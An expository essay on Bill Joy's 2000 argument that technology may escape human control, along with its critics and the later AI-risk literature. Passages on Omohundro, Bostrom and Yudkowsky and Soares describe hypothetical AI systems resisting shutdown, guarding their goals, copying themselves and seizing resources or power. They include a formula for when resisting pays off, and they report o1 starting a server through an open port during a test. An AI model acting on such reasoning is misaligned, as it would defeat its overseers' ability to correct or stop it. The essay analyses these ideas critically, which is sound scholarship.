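# Can Advanced Technologies Escape Human Control? The Argument from Unintended Consequences

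## The dispute that began in 2000 and the words it turns on

Proponents of the argument from unintended consequences hold that powerful inventions have effects too complex to predict, that some can spread or act without further human help, and that people may therefore start something nobody can stop. Opponents answer that no invention acts on a society by itself, because people, firms, courts and governments shape what it becomes, and that engineers can build safeguards into it. Both positions are old, but the modern dispute began in 2000, when the American computer scientist Bill Joy applied the argument to genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics in his essay *Why the future doesn't need us*.

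### Joy's essay and the first replies

Joy was chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a computer maker he had helped found, and had developed much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, so nobody could easily take him for an enemy of machines. He dated his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar. Kurzweil expected humans to merge with robots and come close to immortality, and he gave Joy part of a book he was about to publish. The passage that troubled Joy most described a society that leaves one decision after another to its machines, because they decide better, until it depends on them so heavily that it could not survive switching them off. Readers of the book learn only on the next page that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people over 17 years. Joy thought Kaczynski was criminally insane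 but that his reasoning in this passage deserved an answer. Joy proposed relinquishment, which meant limiting dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

The April 2000 issue of the technology magazine Wired, which carried the essay, went on sale on March 13. The journalist John Markoff (2000) reported on the essay the same day and collected reactions from Joy's peers. Nathan Myhrvold, on leave as Microsoft's chief technology officer, replied that people have always made apocalyptic predictions about technology, and that they usually claim the next generation will be the one that is really different. The computer scientist Danny Hillis said that very few technologists try to look at the whole picture, and that most who do tend toward optimism. Later that week the news site The Register (2000), in *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us*, recommended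 the essay but doubted that a robotic world was possible within a lifetime, citing the "relative failure" of artificial intelligence. By July, Sid Karin (2000), who directed a US supercomputing partnership, had described how Joy took his worries to Aspen Institute forums and CNN.

John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, answered Joy on April 13 in the business magazine The Industry Standard. Brown and Duguid (2000), in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, accused Joy of tunnel vision, saying he saw the technology clearly but left out the social forces that steer it. The American Association for the Advancement of Science reprinted the piece in a yearbook. Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, expanded it into a book chapter and directly addressed self-replication, which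 they had barely mentioned in the magazine. Kurzweil also answered Joy in October 2000. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, argued that the developments Joy feared were inevitable and proposed ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead of relinquishment.

### The technologies as they stood

Joy used the abbreviation GNR for genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, and he counted intelligent machines under robotics. The fields were at very different stages.

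Genetic engineering, the direct alteration of an organism's genes, was already an industry. By Joy's account, the US Department of Agriculture had approved about 50 engineered crops for unlimited release. Nanotechnology, as Joy used the term, meant building things molecule by molecule with tiny machines called assemblers, none of which existed. Two of the field's main proponents, Ralph Merkle and Eric Drexler, had simulated molecular designs on computers at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where Brown was director. Brown and Duguid accepted that the simulations showed such devices were possible in theory, but they knew of no detailed route from simulation to a working system and thought useful ones were decades away. Joy expected the enabling breakthrough within about 20 years.

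In 2000, robots were factory machines, the first commercial pet robots and experimental laboratory robots that could change shape. AI programs could beat a chess champion, and software "bots" could search the internet, but Brown and Duguid judged computer science about as far as ever from a machine with the learning abilities or common sense of a five-year-old. Joy did not claim otherwise about the machines of his day. He extrapolated from computing power, which he expected to reach human level by about 2030. The two sides could therefore disagree about the future while agreeing on nearly every fact about the present.

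### Merton's five sources

Social scientists had a theory of such surprises long before Joy wrote. In 1936 the sociologist Robert K. Merton published a short paper, "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action", which identified five reasons why deliberate acts so often have results that the actor did not expect. Merton noted that these results need not be bad.

The most obvious cause is ignorance. People act on partial knowledge, and Merton thought they often have good reason to, since learning more takes time and effort they need for other things. Error means misjudging what there is to know. Merton's main example is someone who, out of habit, repeats an action that worked before without noticing that circumstances have changed. The "imperious immediacy of interest" was his term for wanting an immediate result so badly that one does not consider later ones. Basic values can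 have the same effect, because a person who feels bound to act in a certain way does not weigh the results at all. Here Merton drew on Max Weber, who had argued that the Protestant ethic of work and thrift made believers rich and that their wealth then weakened the ethic. Finally, a public prediction becomes part of the situation it describes, and people respond to it. Marx predicted ever deeper misery for workers, and Merton suggested that socialist preaching about this misery helped spread the labour organisations that kept it from deepening.

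Joy's diagnosis touches on four of the five. He blamed the complexity of systems with many interacting parts (ignorance), designers' habit of overestimating their abilities (error), and the "rapture of discovery", in which scientists fail to see where their inventions lead (immediacy). He also cited Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the making of the atomic bomb and who maintained in November 1945 that a scientist must believe knowledge is good in itself and accept the consequences (basic values).

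Joy's critics built their case on prediction, the source that he left out. Brown and Duguid called the forecasts of Thomas Malthus, who expected population to outrun food, and of H. G. Wells, who expected technology to crush society, "self-unfulfilling prophecies". They argued that each man's warning helped to prevent the future he was sure of, and that Joy's might do the same. They did not show that anybody averted famine because of Malthus, and better farming is at least as good an explanation. Still, a warning can help to prevent what it predicts, and if Joy's does, his essay is one of the brakes that he could not find. This works only if the warning comes early enough and somebody is able to act on it.

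### Unintended, unforeseen, unforeseeable, uncontrollable

Merton wrote of unanticipated consequences and Joy of unintended ones, but the conclusion that frightened Joy was about control. Writers on all sides shift between these terms, and much of their argument depends on those shifts.

A consequence is unintended if the actor did not aim at it, whether or not anyone expected it. A person who drives to work does not intend the exhaust fumes but knows about them. A consequence is unforeseen if the actor did not expect it, and unforeseeable if the actor could not have expected it, given the knowledge and methods of the time. It is uncontrollable if, once it has begun, nobody can stop or reverse it in time.

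An unforeseeable consequence is also unforeseen, and therefore unintended, since people can hardly aim at a result that never occurred to them. The reverse does not hold, because many unintended results are easy to foresee, and many unforeseen ones would have come to light if somebody had checked.

Being surprised by a technology is different from losing control of it. A programmer may be surprised by a fault in a program and fix it the same afternoon. A terrorist who releases an engineered plague, the case that worried Joy most about genetics, foresees and intends the result but might be as powerless as anyone else to stop it. Joy's appeal to complexity therefore supports only the claim that technologies will surprise us. To argue that we will lose control of them, he needed a further premise, that the trouble will spread faster than people can respond. He based that premise on self-replication,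 the making of copies that can themselves make copies.

### Antibiotic resistance

Joy's leading example shows how much the choice of word matters. He suggested that the overuse of antibiotics had led to what might be the biggest problem of unintended consequences so far, bacteria that the drugs no longer kill. He presented it as one of the "surprises" that complex systems produce.

Resistance was certainly unintended, since no doctor aimed at it, but it was hardly a surprise. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned of it at the end of his Nobel lecture in December 1945, *Penicillin* (Fleming, 1945). He said that microbes exposed in the laboratory to doses too weak to kill them easily became resistant, and that the same thing had occasionally happened in the body. Then he imagined a day when anyone could buy the drug in a shop. A Mr. X has a sore throat and takes enough penicillin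 to make his streptococci resistant but not enough to kill them. He infects his wife, who gets pneumonia, and Fleming held him responsible for her death when the treatment fails.

Fleming foresaw only part of the problem. He advised using enough penicillin, which addresses patients who take too little, whereas Joy complained that people take too much. A country could follow Fleming's advice exactly and still breed resistance by giving full courses to people who did not need them. Joy recalled that his grandmother, who had worked as a nurse since before the First World War, strongly opposed the overuse of antibiotics, yet overuse continued despite such warnings. This looks much less like what Merton called ignorance than what he called immediacy of interest, since people want a sore throat treated now, and the resistant streptococcus becomes a problem later for someone else.

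The standard estimate of deaths from bacterial resistance comes from the Global Burden of Disease project, an international effort to model causes of death. *Antimicrobial Resistance in Pediatric Infections* gives the project's figures for 2021 as 1.14 million deaths attributable to resistance and 4.71 million associated with it. The numbers differ because they use different comparisons, as Robles Aguilar (2026) explains in *1990–2021 trend in fatal burden from infections resistant to antibiotics*. The attributable figure counts deaths that would not have happened if the same infections had responded to drugs. The associated figure counts deaths that would not have happened if the resistant infections had never occurred. The project forecasts that resistance will directly kill up to 39 million people between 2025 and 2050, as La Nouvelle Tribune's *Antibiotiques* (2026) reports.

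These are model estimates, and they may be too low. Gavi's *Drug resistance could be behind twice as many Asian hospital deaths* (2026) describes a study of 10,000 patients in 19 Asian countries. The study found that drug resistance was responsible for a much larger share of hospital deaths from severe infections than expected from the models.

The evidence is mixed on whether resistance is also uncontrollable. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that deaths linked to resistance among children under five fell from 488,000 in 1990 to 193,000 in 2021, thanks to vaccination and infection prevention. Among people aged 70 and over, they rose by 90 percent in the same period. Preventing infections does not make the drugs work again, and since 2018 resistance has increased in more than 40 percent of the bacterium-drug combinations that the World Health Organization tracks.

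Using fewer antibiotics, the obvious remedy, seems to achieve little by itself. Singer and colleagues (2026), in *Burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance associated with modifiable human antibiotic consumption*, compared antibiotic use with resistance across 114 countries and estimated that 10 percent less use would be associated with about 38,000 fewer attributable deaths a year, roughly 3 percent of the 2021 toll. The estimate is rough because the study is observational and has little data from poor countries. Governments also haven't tried very hard. Nearly nine in ten countries have a national plan against resistance, but only 42 countries fund, use and check theirs, according to The Straits Times' *Drug-resistant infections putting modern medicine at risk, WHO warns* (2026).

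So people can reduce the deaths but have not managed to reverse the process behind them. Joy's example supports the worry that people can foresee harm, say so in public, and carry on anyway. It is only weak support for the idea that we lose control of technology because we cannot foresee its effects.

### Who has lost control?

Calling a technology uncontrollable leaves open who has failed to control it. Once factories were making penicillin, Fleming had no power over how the world used it, but health ministries, hospitals and vaccine makers had some power and still do. It helps to distinguish developer control, the ability of a technology's builders to direct, correct or stop it, from societal control, the ability of anyone at all to do so.

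A case from the months after Joy's essay shows a company losing control of its product while others could still limit the damage. Aventis CropScience had licensed StarLink, a maize engineered to resist insects, which American regulators had approved for animal feed but not for people. In 2000 traces of it turned up in human food, and the company could not remove its genes from the grain supply. Brown and Duguid describe how the grain company Archer Daniels Midland had to reject carloads that might contain StarLink. They compare Aventis's licensing income of less than $1 million with clean-up costs of hundreds of millions, figures that showed other seed companies how much a similar failure could cost them. StarLink was a fairly easy test, however, because maize depends on farmers to plant it and buyers could refuse it, and neither would be true of an engineered virus.

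If nobody in society can stop a technology, its developers can't either, because they are part of society. But when the developers can't stop it, others might still be able to. Societal control in this sense also need not be democratic or kind. In the passage that disturbed Joy, Kaczynski described a second future in which a tiny elite controls the machines and has no further use for the rest of humanity. Humans still control the machines in that future, so the objection is to who controls them.

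### Where the positions part

Joy, Kurzweil, and Brown and Duguid all accept that new technologies have results that nobody aimed at. Their quarrel, and the one that others have carried on since, is over narrower questions:

- Does self-replication, or the ability of a machine to learn, make a technology different in kind from penicillin or maize, so that the usual social responses would come too late?
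- Can engineers build limits in beforehand, and can they predict what their systems will do well enough to know that the limits will hold?
- Does technology follow a course of its own, as Kurzweil's talk of inevitability implies, or do technology and society shape each other, as Brown and Duguid maintain?
- When people do lose control of something, how often do they get it back, and how much damage comes first?
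- If nobody knows the consequences, is that a reason to hold back? And could competing firms and states hold back even if they agreed that they should?

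## The case that technologies can escape control

Joy spread his argument through a long essay that is partly a memoir, and he made several of its points by quoting other people. Put in order, the argument has six premises and concludes in favor of relinquishment. Some of the premises have much better support than others, and they describe different ways of losing control.

### Joy's premises

Joy's argument rested mainly on self-replication. He wrote that a bomb blows up only once, but one "bot" can become many. He had spent 25 years working on computer networks, where self-copying messages can also get out of control, but he considered this a nuisance because at worst it takes down a network. An engineered virus or a molecular assembler would copy itself in the physical world. If it doubled every hour, one copy would become more than a billion in 30 hours, so a spill that one technician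 could have cleaned up at the start would grow into one that no one could contain.

But nothing keeps doubling for ever. A population of replicators grows if each one makes, on average, more than one surviving copy before it wears out or somebody destroys it, and dies out if the average is below one. Joy therefore also had to claim that the new replicators would multiply faster than people could destroy them. He took this claim from Eric Drexler, who had imagined artificial "bacteria" that spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust in days, the scenario known as grey goo. Drexler thought such replicators could easily be too tough and fast to stop, "at least if we make no preparation". When Joy reread Drexler's book, he found some of the proposed preparations naive, and much of the disagreement between the two men is about those preparations.

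The next premise is that knowledge alone would be enough to cause mass destruction. Nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons tended to require large facilities. Joy thought the new technologies would need none of these, so the power to kill on a huge scale would pass from states to small groups and individuals. Companies were developing these technologies for profit, and the knowledge behind them, unlike uranium, can be copied freely.

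Joy gave little evidence for this claim. He illustrated it with Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist makes a new disease to avenge the murder of his family. Joy remarked that we were lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician. But Herbert's character is already an expert. Knowing how to do something in a laboratory is different from being able to do it, and Joy gave no example of a small group that had turned such knowledge into ability.

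Joy argued that changes to a system of many interacting parts cascade unpredictably. This premise matters mainly because it weakens confidence in safeguards. If people cannot predict how a system will behave, they cannot be sure that its built-in limits will hold. Besides antibiotics, Joy cited the campaigns against malaria, in which the mosquitoes became resistant to DDT and the parasites to several drugs.

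Joy also gave a counterexample, in which physicists assessed a danger in advance by calculation. Before the first atomic test in 1945, a calculation by Edward Teller made them worry that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. A revised calculation put the chance at three in a million, and Teller later ruled it out altogether. The physicists had no such method for predicting what other governments would do once the bomb existed, and Joy said that prediction is hardest when human actions are involved.

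Joy also believed that dangerous projects gather momentum. Each step looks small and sensible, there is money to be made, and a rival may develop the technology first. His example is the atomic bomb. Oppenheimer and his colleagues began work because they feared Hitler would get one. Shortly after Germany's defeat in May 1945, some of the physicists met and suggested that perhaps the effort should stop. Oppenheimer argued for continuing because the United Nations, which was about to be formed, should know that atomic weapons existed. Joy found this reason strange and thought it more likely that the project had too much momentum, with the first test so near.

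But the United States was still at war with Japan, and Joy himself mentioned how strongly Americans wanted to end that war quickly. The project still had a purpose, so it did not need momentum to keep going. The arms race that followed is a better example, because distrust on each side was enough to keep both countries building. In 1946 the United States proposed a plan for international control of nuclear work to the United Nations, which never adopted it. The Soviet Union exploded a bomb in 1949, and by 1955 both countries had tested hydrogen bombs that aircraft could carry.

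### Drift and the competition between species

Joy took his premise about dependence on machines from a passage by Theodore Kaczynski that he had found in Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Kurzweil had taken it from the manifesto that The New York Times and The Washington Post published under duress, in the hope of ending Kaczynski's bombings. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous. One of the bombs had gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist, and Joy felt that he could easily have been the next target. Kaczynski's crimes have no bearing on whether the reasoning in the passage is sound.

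Kaczynski supposes that computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people can. Then either the machines make all their own decisions or people keep control over them. In the first case, people let machines decide more and more because the machines' decisions bring better results, though nobody hands over power on purpose and no machine seizes it. Meanwhile, society becomes too complex for humans to intelligently make the decisions that keep it running. By then the machines are in effective control, and people cannot turn them off because doing so would amount to suicide.

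Kaczynski's argument does not require anyone to make an obvious mistake, or machines to have ambitions. Delegating each decision is an improvement at the time, and the harm comes only from the combined effect. The argument does assume that people lose the ability to do what they have delegated and that they keep no slower system in reserve, and either assumption could be false. Writers on AI now discuss a related process called gradual disempowerment.

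Kaczynski expected the second case, in which a tiny elite controls the machines, to be no better. The elite might exterminate everybody else, lower their birth rate until they died out, or, if it was soft-hearted, look after them like domestic animals.

Joy found support in another book, *Robot*, by Hans Moravec, a founder of the large robotics research programme at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec wrote that when the isthmus of Panama rose and joined the two Americas, northern mammals with slightly more effective metabolisms and nervous systems eliminated almost all the competing southern marsupials in only a few thousand years. He argued that robots would do the same to people in a completely free market. Robotic industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, driving prices so high that people could no longer afford to live. Moravec acknowledged that real markets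 are not completely free, and that governments could tax the robots and support people in style, "perhaps for a long while".

If people own the robots, the earnings go to people, though perhaps to very few, who would resemble the elite Kaczynski described. The comparison with the marsupials works only if the robots acquire land and energy for purposes of their own. The passage that Joy quotes does not explain where such purposes would come from, and the later argument about AI is largely an attempt to explain them.

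### From shields to relinquishment

Joy's remaining premise is that people cannot protect themselves with defensive technology. Drexler had proposed an "active shield", a kind of immune system for the biosphere that would destroy dangerous replicators. Joy answered that the shield might attack the biosphere itself, as in an autoimmune disease. He thought developing shields against genetic and robotic technologies would likewise have side effects at least as dangerous as the technologies themselves. This worry is reasonable for Drexler's shield, which would have to be very powerful to hunt down replicators everywhere, but it is false as a general rule. Vaccines are shields against replicators, and they have helped reduce deaths from resistant infections among young children without creating a comparable danger.

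Joy concluded that relinquishment was the only realistic course after rejecting the alternatives. He objected that moving humanity into space would leave most people behind, and that the emigrants might take their problems with them. He also rejected shields. He found the risk of carrying on as before intolerable. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more, and even Kurzweil, whom people had always accused of optimism, gave humanity only a better than even chance of making it through.

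Joy wanted to limit the pursuit of knowledge as well as the making of devices, because he believed that knowledge alone was enough to make them. Inspectors can guard uranium, but if a technology needs no rare material, there is little left to guard once the knowledge is out. He also thought that the breakthrough to self-replication might come suddenly, so people who waited for a disaster to persuade them might act too late. He cited the American decision to give up biological weapons, which the 1972 convention against them built on, as evidence that relinquishment could work. He proposed an ethical code for scientists resembling the Hippocratic oath and inspections on an unprecedented scale, and he expected strong resistance to the resulting loss of privacy.

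This proposal is in tension with the argument for it. If profit and rivalry drive technology as hard as Joy said, it is difficult to see who would agree to stop, and if people can agree to stop, technology is less out of control than he feared. Joy's answer was that people "aren't trying yet". On that reading, momentum carries people into disaster if they do nothing, but they can overcome it with a serious effort. The position is consistent, but it is a warning about what will happen by default, which is much weaker than the claim that nobody can control technology.

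### Accident, misuse and drift

Joy wrote of "accidents and abuses", and his premises fit fairly well under those two headings and a third, drift. In an accident, a replicator escapes from a laboratory. Self-replication causes the damage, and complexity explains why the precautions failed. In misuse, somebody releases the replicator deliberately. Complexity matters less here, because the attacker gets roughly the result he wanted, but whether knowledge alone is enough becomes crucial. Drift requires neither a replicator nor a malicious actor. People grow more dependent on technology, and profit and rivalry discourage them from turning back. The premise about shields applies only to accidents and misuse, because drift involves nothing a shield could attack.

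Refuting one of these arguments therefore doesn't refute the others. If physicists proved grey goo impossible, a terrorist could still release a virus, and perfect security in every laboratory would not reduce people's dependence on technology.

Misuse is the hardest case to describe as a technology escaping control. One can object that when a terrorist releases a plague, the technology does exactly what a person intended, and that it is the terrorist who has escaped control.

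This view is right about how misuse begins. Finding the person behind a planned attack can prevent it, but that does not help against a laboratory leak. The view is also right about weapons that do not spread, because every missile needs a separate human decision. But a contagious disease can spread after a single decision to release it, and then even the terrorist who released it cannot stop it. At that point nobody has control in the sense that matters to Joy, although somebody chose the result.

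Numbers matter as well. Suppose that a million people are able to make such a plague and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does it is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.63$$

If only ten governments had the ability, each with the same chance, the figure would be about one in 100,000. These inputs are invented, but they illustrate why Joy was so troubled by the "empowerment of extreme individuals". As the number of capable people grows, the outcome depends less on what any one person or government decides. The objection therefore holds for misuse when a few people do damage that others can contain, but fails when the damage spreads by itself and too many people can start it. Whether any real technology fits the second case depends on the unproved premise that knowledge is enough.

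### From copying to pursuing goals

Joy feared robots mainly because they could reproduce. He wrote that once an intelligent robot existed, it would be a small step to a robot species that made evolved copies of itself. He said very little about what the robots would be trying to do. The argument about AI that developed after 2000 starts with that question.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of this argument. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that an AI system with a harmless goal could still be harmful. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, gave the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess if it is turned off, which is a very bad outcome by its own standard, so it will try to prevent this. It will also break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. Copying is here a means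 to the machine's goal, whereas Joy saw it as the source of the danger. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reported that his nine-year-old nephew found the logic easy, though people in his audiences had stood up, red in the face, to shout at him.

Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever that goal is and however engineers built the system. He argued that such a system benefits from improving its own software, because better software helps it pursue its goal from then on, and that it treats any barrier to improvement as a problem to solve. It also protects its goal from alteration, because a later version with a different goal would stop pursuing the current one. For almost any goal, it is more likely to succeed if it keeps running and has more resources. He called these tendencies drives, meaning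 that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

Real systems may have muddled goals, and Omohundro used a piece of mathematics to argue that they would not stay muddled. Suppose that somebody prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. He will pay a little for each move and end up where he started, with less money. An agent that avoids all such traps behaves as if it gave every outcome a numerical value, called its utility, and chose the action with the highest expected utility:

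$$EU(a) = \sum_i P(o_i \mid a)\,U(o_i)$$

Here $P(o_i \mid a)$ is the probability the agent assigns to outcome $o_i$ if it takes action $a$, and $U(o_i)$ is the utility of that outcome. Omohundro expected that a machine able to inspect itself would remove its inconsistencies until it came close to this ideal.

The step assumes that removing inconsistencies is worth the trouble. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who otherwise built on Omohundro's work, doubted that it always is. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he pointed out that an agent loses little by keeping its inconsistencies if it doesn't expect anyone to exploit them, and it saves some effort. The theorem also doesn't restrict what the agent values. A machine that assigned the highest utility to obeying its operators, even when they told it to stop, would satisfy the formula as well as the chess robot does.

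Even a machine with a fixed long-term goal does not always do best by resisting. Let $p$ be its chance of reaching the goal if it stays on and $q$ its chance if it is off. Suppose that resisting raises its chance of staying on by $s$, and costs it $c$ in lost chances of reaching the goal. Resistance then makes sense only if

$$s(p - q) > c$$

A weak machine's chance of resisting successfully, $s$, is close to zero, so it does better to cooperate. The same machine, with the same goal, might resist once it was strong enough to succeed. If this is right, good behaviour in a weak machine is poor evidence of how a stronger one will behave.

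### Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He used it to answer the obvious objection that a very intelligent machine would see how silly it is to care only about chess. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so a brilliant machine might care about nothing except calculating the digits of pi. Critics who think full rationality includes moral insight need not disagree, because he did not claim such a machine would be rational in their sense.

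Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, which generalises Omohundro's drives, holds that some intermediate aims are useful for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Giving a machine a modest goal does not necessarily prevent it from pursuing these aims. A machine told to make 32 paperclips might go on acquiring resources to check its count repeatedly, as long as the checking did not set back any of its goals.

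Bostrom acknowledged limits to these claims. The orthogonality thesis concerns which machines are possible, not which are easy to build. The drive for unlimited resources is clearest for a single superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, that has no serious rivals and can expand easily. He admitted that nobody fully understood how the reasons for acquiring resources change when other powerful agents are present. His argument about such drives also lets us predict an AI's aims, but not the actions it would take to pursue them.

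Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a much larger public in 2014. The argument requires a machine whose final goal stays fixed and outweighs everything else. *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), a blog commentary on the book, notes that he supposes only that somebody *could* program one. Showing that somebody will do so requires further premises about how people actually build AI. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a philosophical review, call the whole argument the Problem of Power-Seeking and present it as a claim that holds "under certain assumptions".

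### Russell, Yudkowsky and Soares on where the goals come from

Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, argued in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that people cannot write down everything they care about, so any objective they give a machine leaves something out. The more capable the machine is, the more thoroughly it sacrifices whatever was left out. This is why Russell, in a remark that MIRI quotes, said that the field's goal is to make better decision-making systems, "And that is the problem." His argument assumes that the machine treats its objective as complete and final, an assumption he thought engineers should abandon.

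Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Nate Soares leads. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they are more pessimistic than Russell, who feared that people would give a machine the wrong objective. They argue that with present methods nobody can reliably give a machine a chosen objective at all.

Yudkowsky and Soares begin with how companies make AI. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains that training starts with billions of random numbers, called weights, which an automatic process adjusts repeatedly until the system gives good answers. Engineers can read the weights but cannot tell from them how the system will behave, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares call AI systems "grown, not crafted".

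Proponents also argue that training a system to succeed trains it to behave as if it wanted things. They mean "wanted" in the sense that the chess program Stockfish wants to win, which doesn't imply emotion. MIRI's *The Problem*, a statement of the institute's position, argues that solving hard problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal, since both require getting round one obstacle after another. AI Impacts, a research group, adds that goal-directed behaviour is likely to be worth money, so somebody will probably build it on purpose.

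Yudkowsky and Soares cite a test in which OpenAI's model o1 had to retrieve files by breaking into computer systems. The programmers had forgotten to start one of the servers, and o1 found an open port and started the server itself. o1 showed the kind of persistence Yudkowsky and Soares describe, but in a task that people had given it.

Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution to argue that training produces the wrong goals. Natural selection led our ancestors to energy-rich food by giving them a taste for sugar. Their descendants invented sucralose, which satisfies that taste but contains no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that training an AI to be helpful will similarly give it some strange preference that matches helpfulness only under training conditions. Kraus (2025) replies in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of their book, that no engineer supervised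 evolution, paused it to check its progress or tried out clever test cases, whereas AI companies can do all of that. This weakens the analogy considerably, but it does not show that companies' checks would catch a preference that appears only in new conditions.

A superintelligence could harm humans without malice. People destroy orangutans' habitat because they want the land, even though most people rather like orangutans. A superintelligence indifferent to humans would likewise use their resources for its own ends. This is the competition between species that Moravec described, but here the machines' goals explain why they compete.

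Under Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, a stronger party still gains from trade with a weaker one. MIRI argues that the law fails when the stronger party gains more by taking than by trading, and gives horses as an example. Once people had cars, they stopped trading with horses and turned the surplus ones into glue.

Yudkowsky and Soares are confident that the machine would win. MIRI quotes Russell's comparison of the world to a larger chessboard on which machines may one day make better moves than people. It asks readers to imagine a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than normal, and says they would make 200 years of scientific progress every week. That speed would give them about 200 years of thinking a week, but MIRI concedes that experiments and other delays would prevent technology from advancing 10,000 times faster. Kraus objects more broadly that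 intelligence is not the same as power, and that tighter security and constant monitoring would leave a hostile machine with fewer options.

Two of Joy's premises reappear here as supporting points. MIRI thinks many plausible takeovers would go through self-replicating organisms or machines, because these can go from undetectable to everywhere in a few doublings. It also warns that the world economy is becoming so entangled with AI that shutting down the most advanced systems will grow more and more costly, which is close to the drift into dependence on machines that Kaczynski described.

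Finally, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that there will be no chance to practise. Adler's review of the book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that they do not think the problem is impossible to solve. They worry that researchers can test safely only on machines too weak to take over, and that the first real test will come with a machine that can. This assumes a sharp break between the weaker machines and the one that can take over. Kraus finds that they never make clear why they expect such a break, and without it each generation of AI might help to make the next one safe.

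MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 percent if governments do not act soon and forcefully. Their account requires at least five things to be true: somebody builds a superintelligent machine, it pursues goals, the goals are wrong, pursuing them is deadly to people, and people cannot stop it. If each has a 90 percent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five is 59 percent. Each would need a chance of about 98 percent for the combined chance to exceed 90 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that this calculation misses the point. According to AI Frontiers, they consider the outcome an "easy call" even though nobody can predict the details. They compare it to being sure that Stockfish will beat a human without knowing which moves it will play, but people are sure about Stockfish because they have watched it win many games.

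## The reply that society keeps control

In Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast, governments, courts and customers matter only until somebody builds the machine. In 2000, Joy's critics complained that his essay left out similar social forces. Brown and Duguid compared the technology in the essay to a juggernaut, but they denied that it was uncontrollable and looked to those forces for control.

### Tunnel vision

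Brown and Duguid used "tunnel vision" to describe forecasting that follows one technology into the future and ignores the people who will buy it, regulate it, protest against it or lose patience with it. They attributed this habit to technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and decides social outcomes. In their 2001 chapter, they pointed out that optimists and pessimists share this belief. Wired had spent most of a decade celebrating digital technology and dismissing governments and institutions as obstacles. Readers who expected technology to make life better had no reason to ask how society could restrain it, so they had no answer when Joy alarmed them.

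The chapter tests determinism against a forecast about office work. Pundits had long predicted that cheap communication would let people leave large firms and work for themselves from home. Self-employment should therefore have risen between 1994 and 1999, when the internet spread widely during an economic boom. Instead, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, the number of self-employed people outside farming fell, the first fall in any five-year span since 1960. This is one statistic from one country, and the forecast may have been early rather than wrong. But it shows how factors a forecaster did not consider can outweigh a real one, in this case cheaper communication.

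Instead of determinism, Brown and Duguid proposed coevolution, the view that technology and society shape each other, so neither can be forecast alone. The printing press and the railway changed societies, but courts, markets, professional networks and social movements also changed how people used those technologies. Their most recent example was the consumer revolt against genetically modified food, which left an industry that had seemed unstoppable struggling within about a year.

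Coevolution undermines confident predictions of safety as much as confident predictions of doom. If nobody can forecast a technology without forecasting society, then nobody can be sure that society will restrain it. Brown and Duguid accepted this, writing that the ties between people, their environment and their technologies guarantee nothing and are merely humanity's best hope.

### Counting to a million

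Forecasters also tend to see the remaining steps as trivial once somebody has taken the first, which Brown and Duguid call counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million". In 1940 the physicist R. M. Langer foresaw nuclear-powered houses and cars and dismissed the remaining problems as "difficulties of detail".

Brown and Duguid found three such leaps in Joy's essay. He went from genetic engineering to a plague, from computer simulations of tiny machines to tiny machines out of control, and from self-copying peptides (short chains of the building blocks of proteins) to a species of robots. The peptide researcher was himself unsure whether he had found the start of something or a curiosity. Brown and Duguid added that each leap would meet "diversions, regulations or controls" on the way.

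This is a fair criticism of Joy, who gave little evidence for several of his steps. But a hard step may only delay the outcome. Brown and Duguid noted that explosive growth does sometimes happen, as it did on the World Wide Web after the release of the Mosaic browser, and that hardly anyone predicts it. This is a problem for a theory that relies on society to respond, because society will have little warning of the real surprises. One of their examples of a breakthrough that was always expected soon but never arrived was software that handles ordinary language, which is now common.

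### What Malthus got wrong

The chapter treats Thomas Malthus as the first person to work out the danger of self-replication in detail. His replicators were human beings. He argued that population grows geometrically, doubling in each period, while food production grows arithmetically, by the same amount in each period. If a period lasts 25 years, then after $n$ periods

$$\text{population} = 2^n, \qquad \text{food} = 1 + n$$

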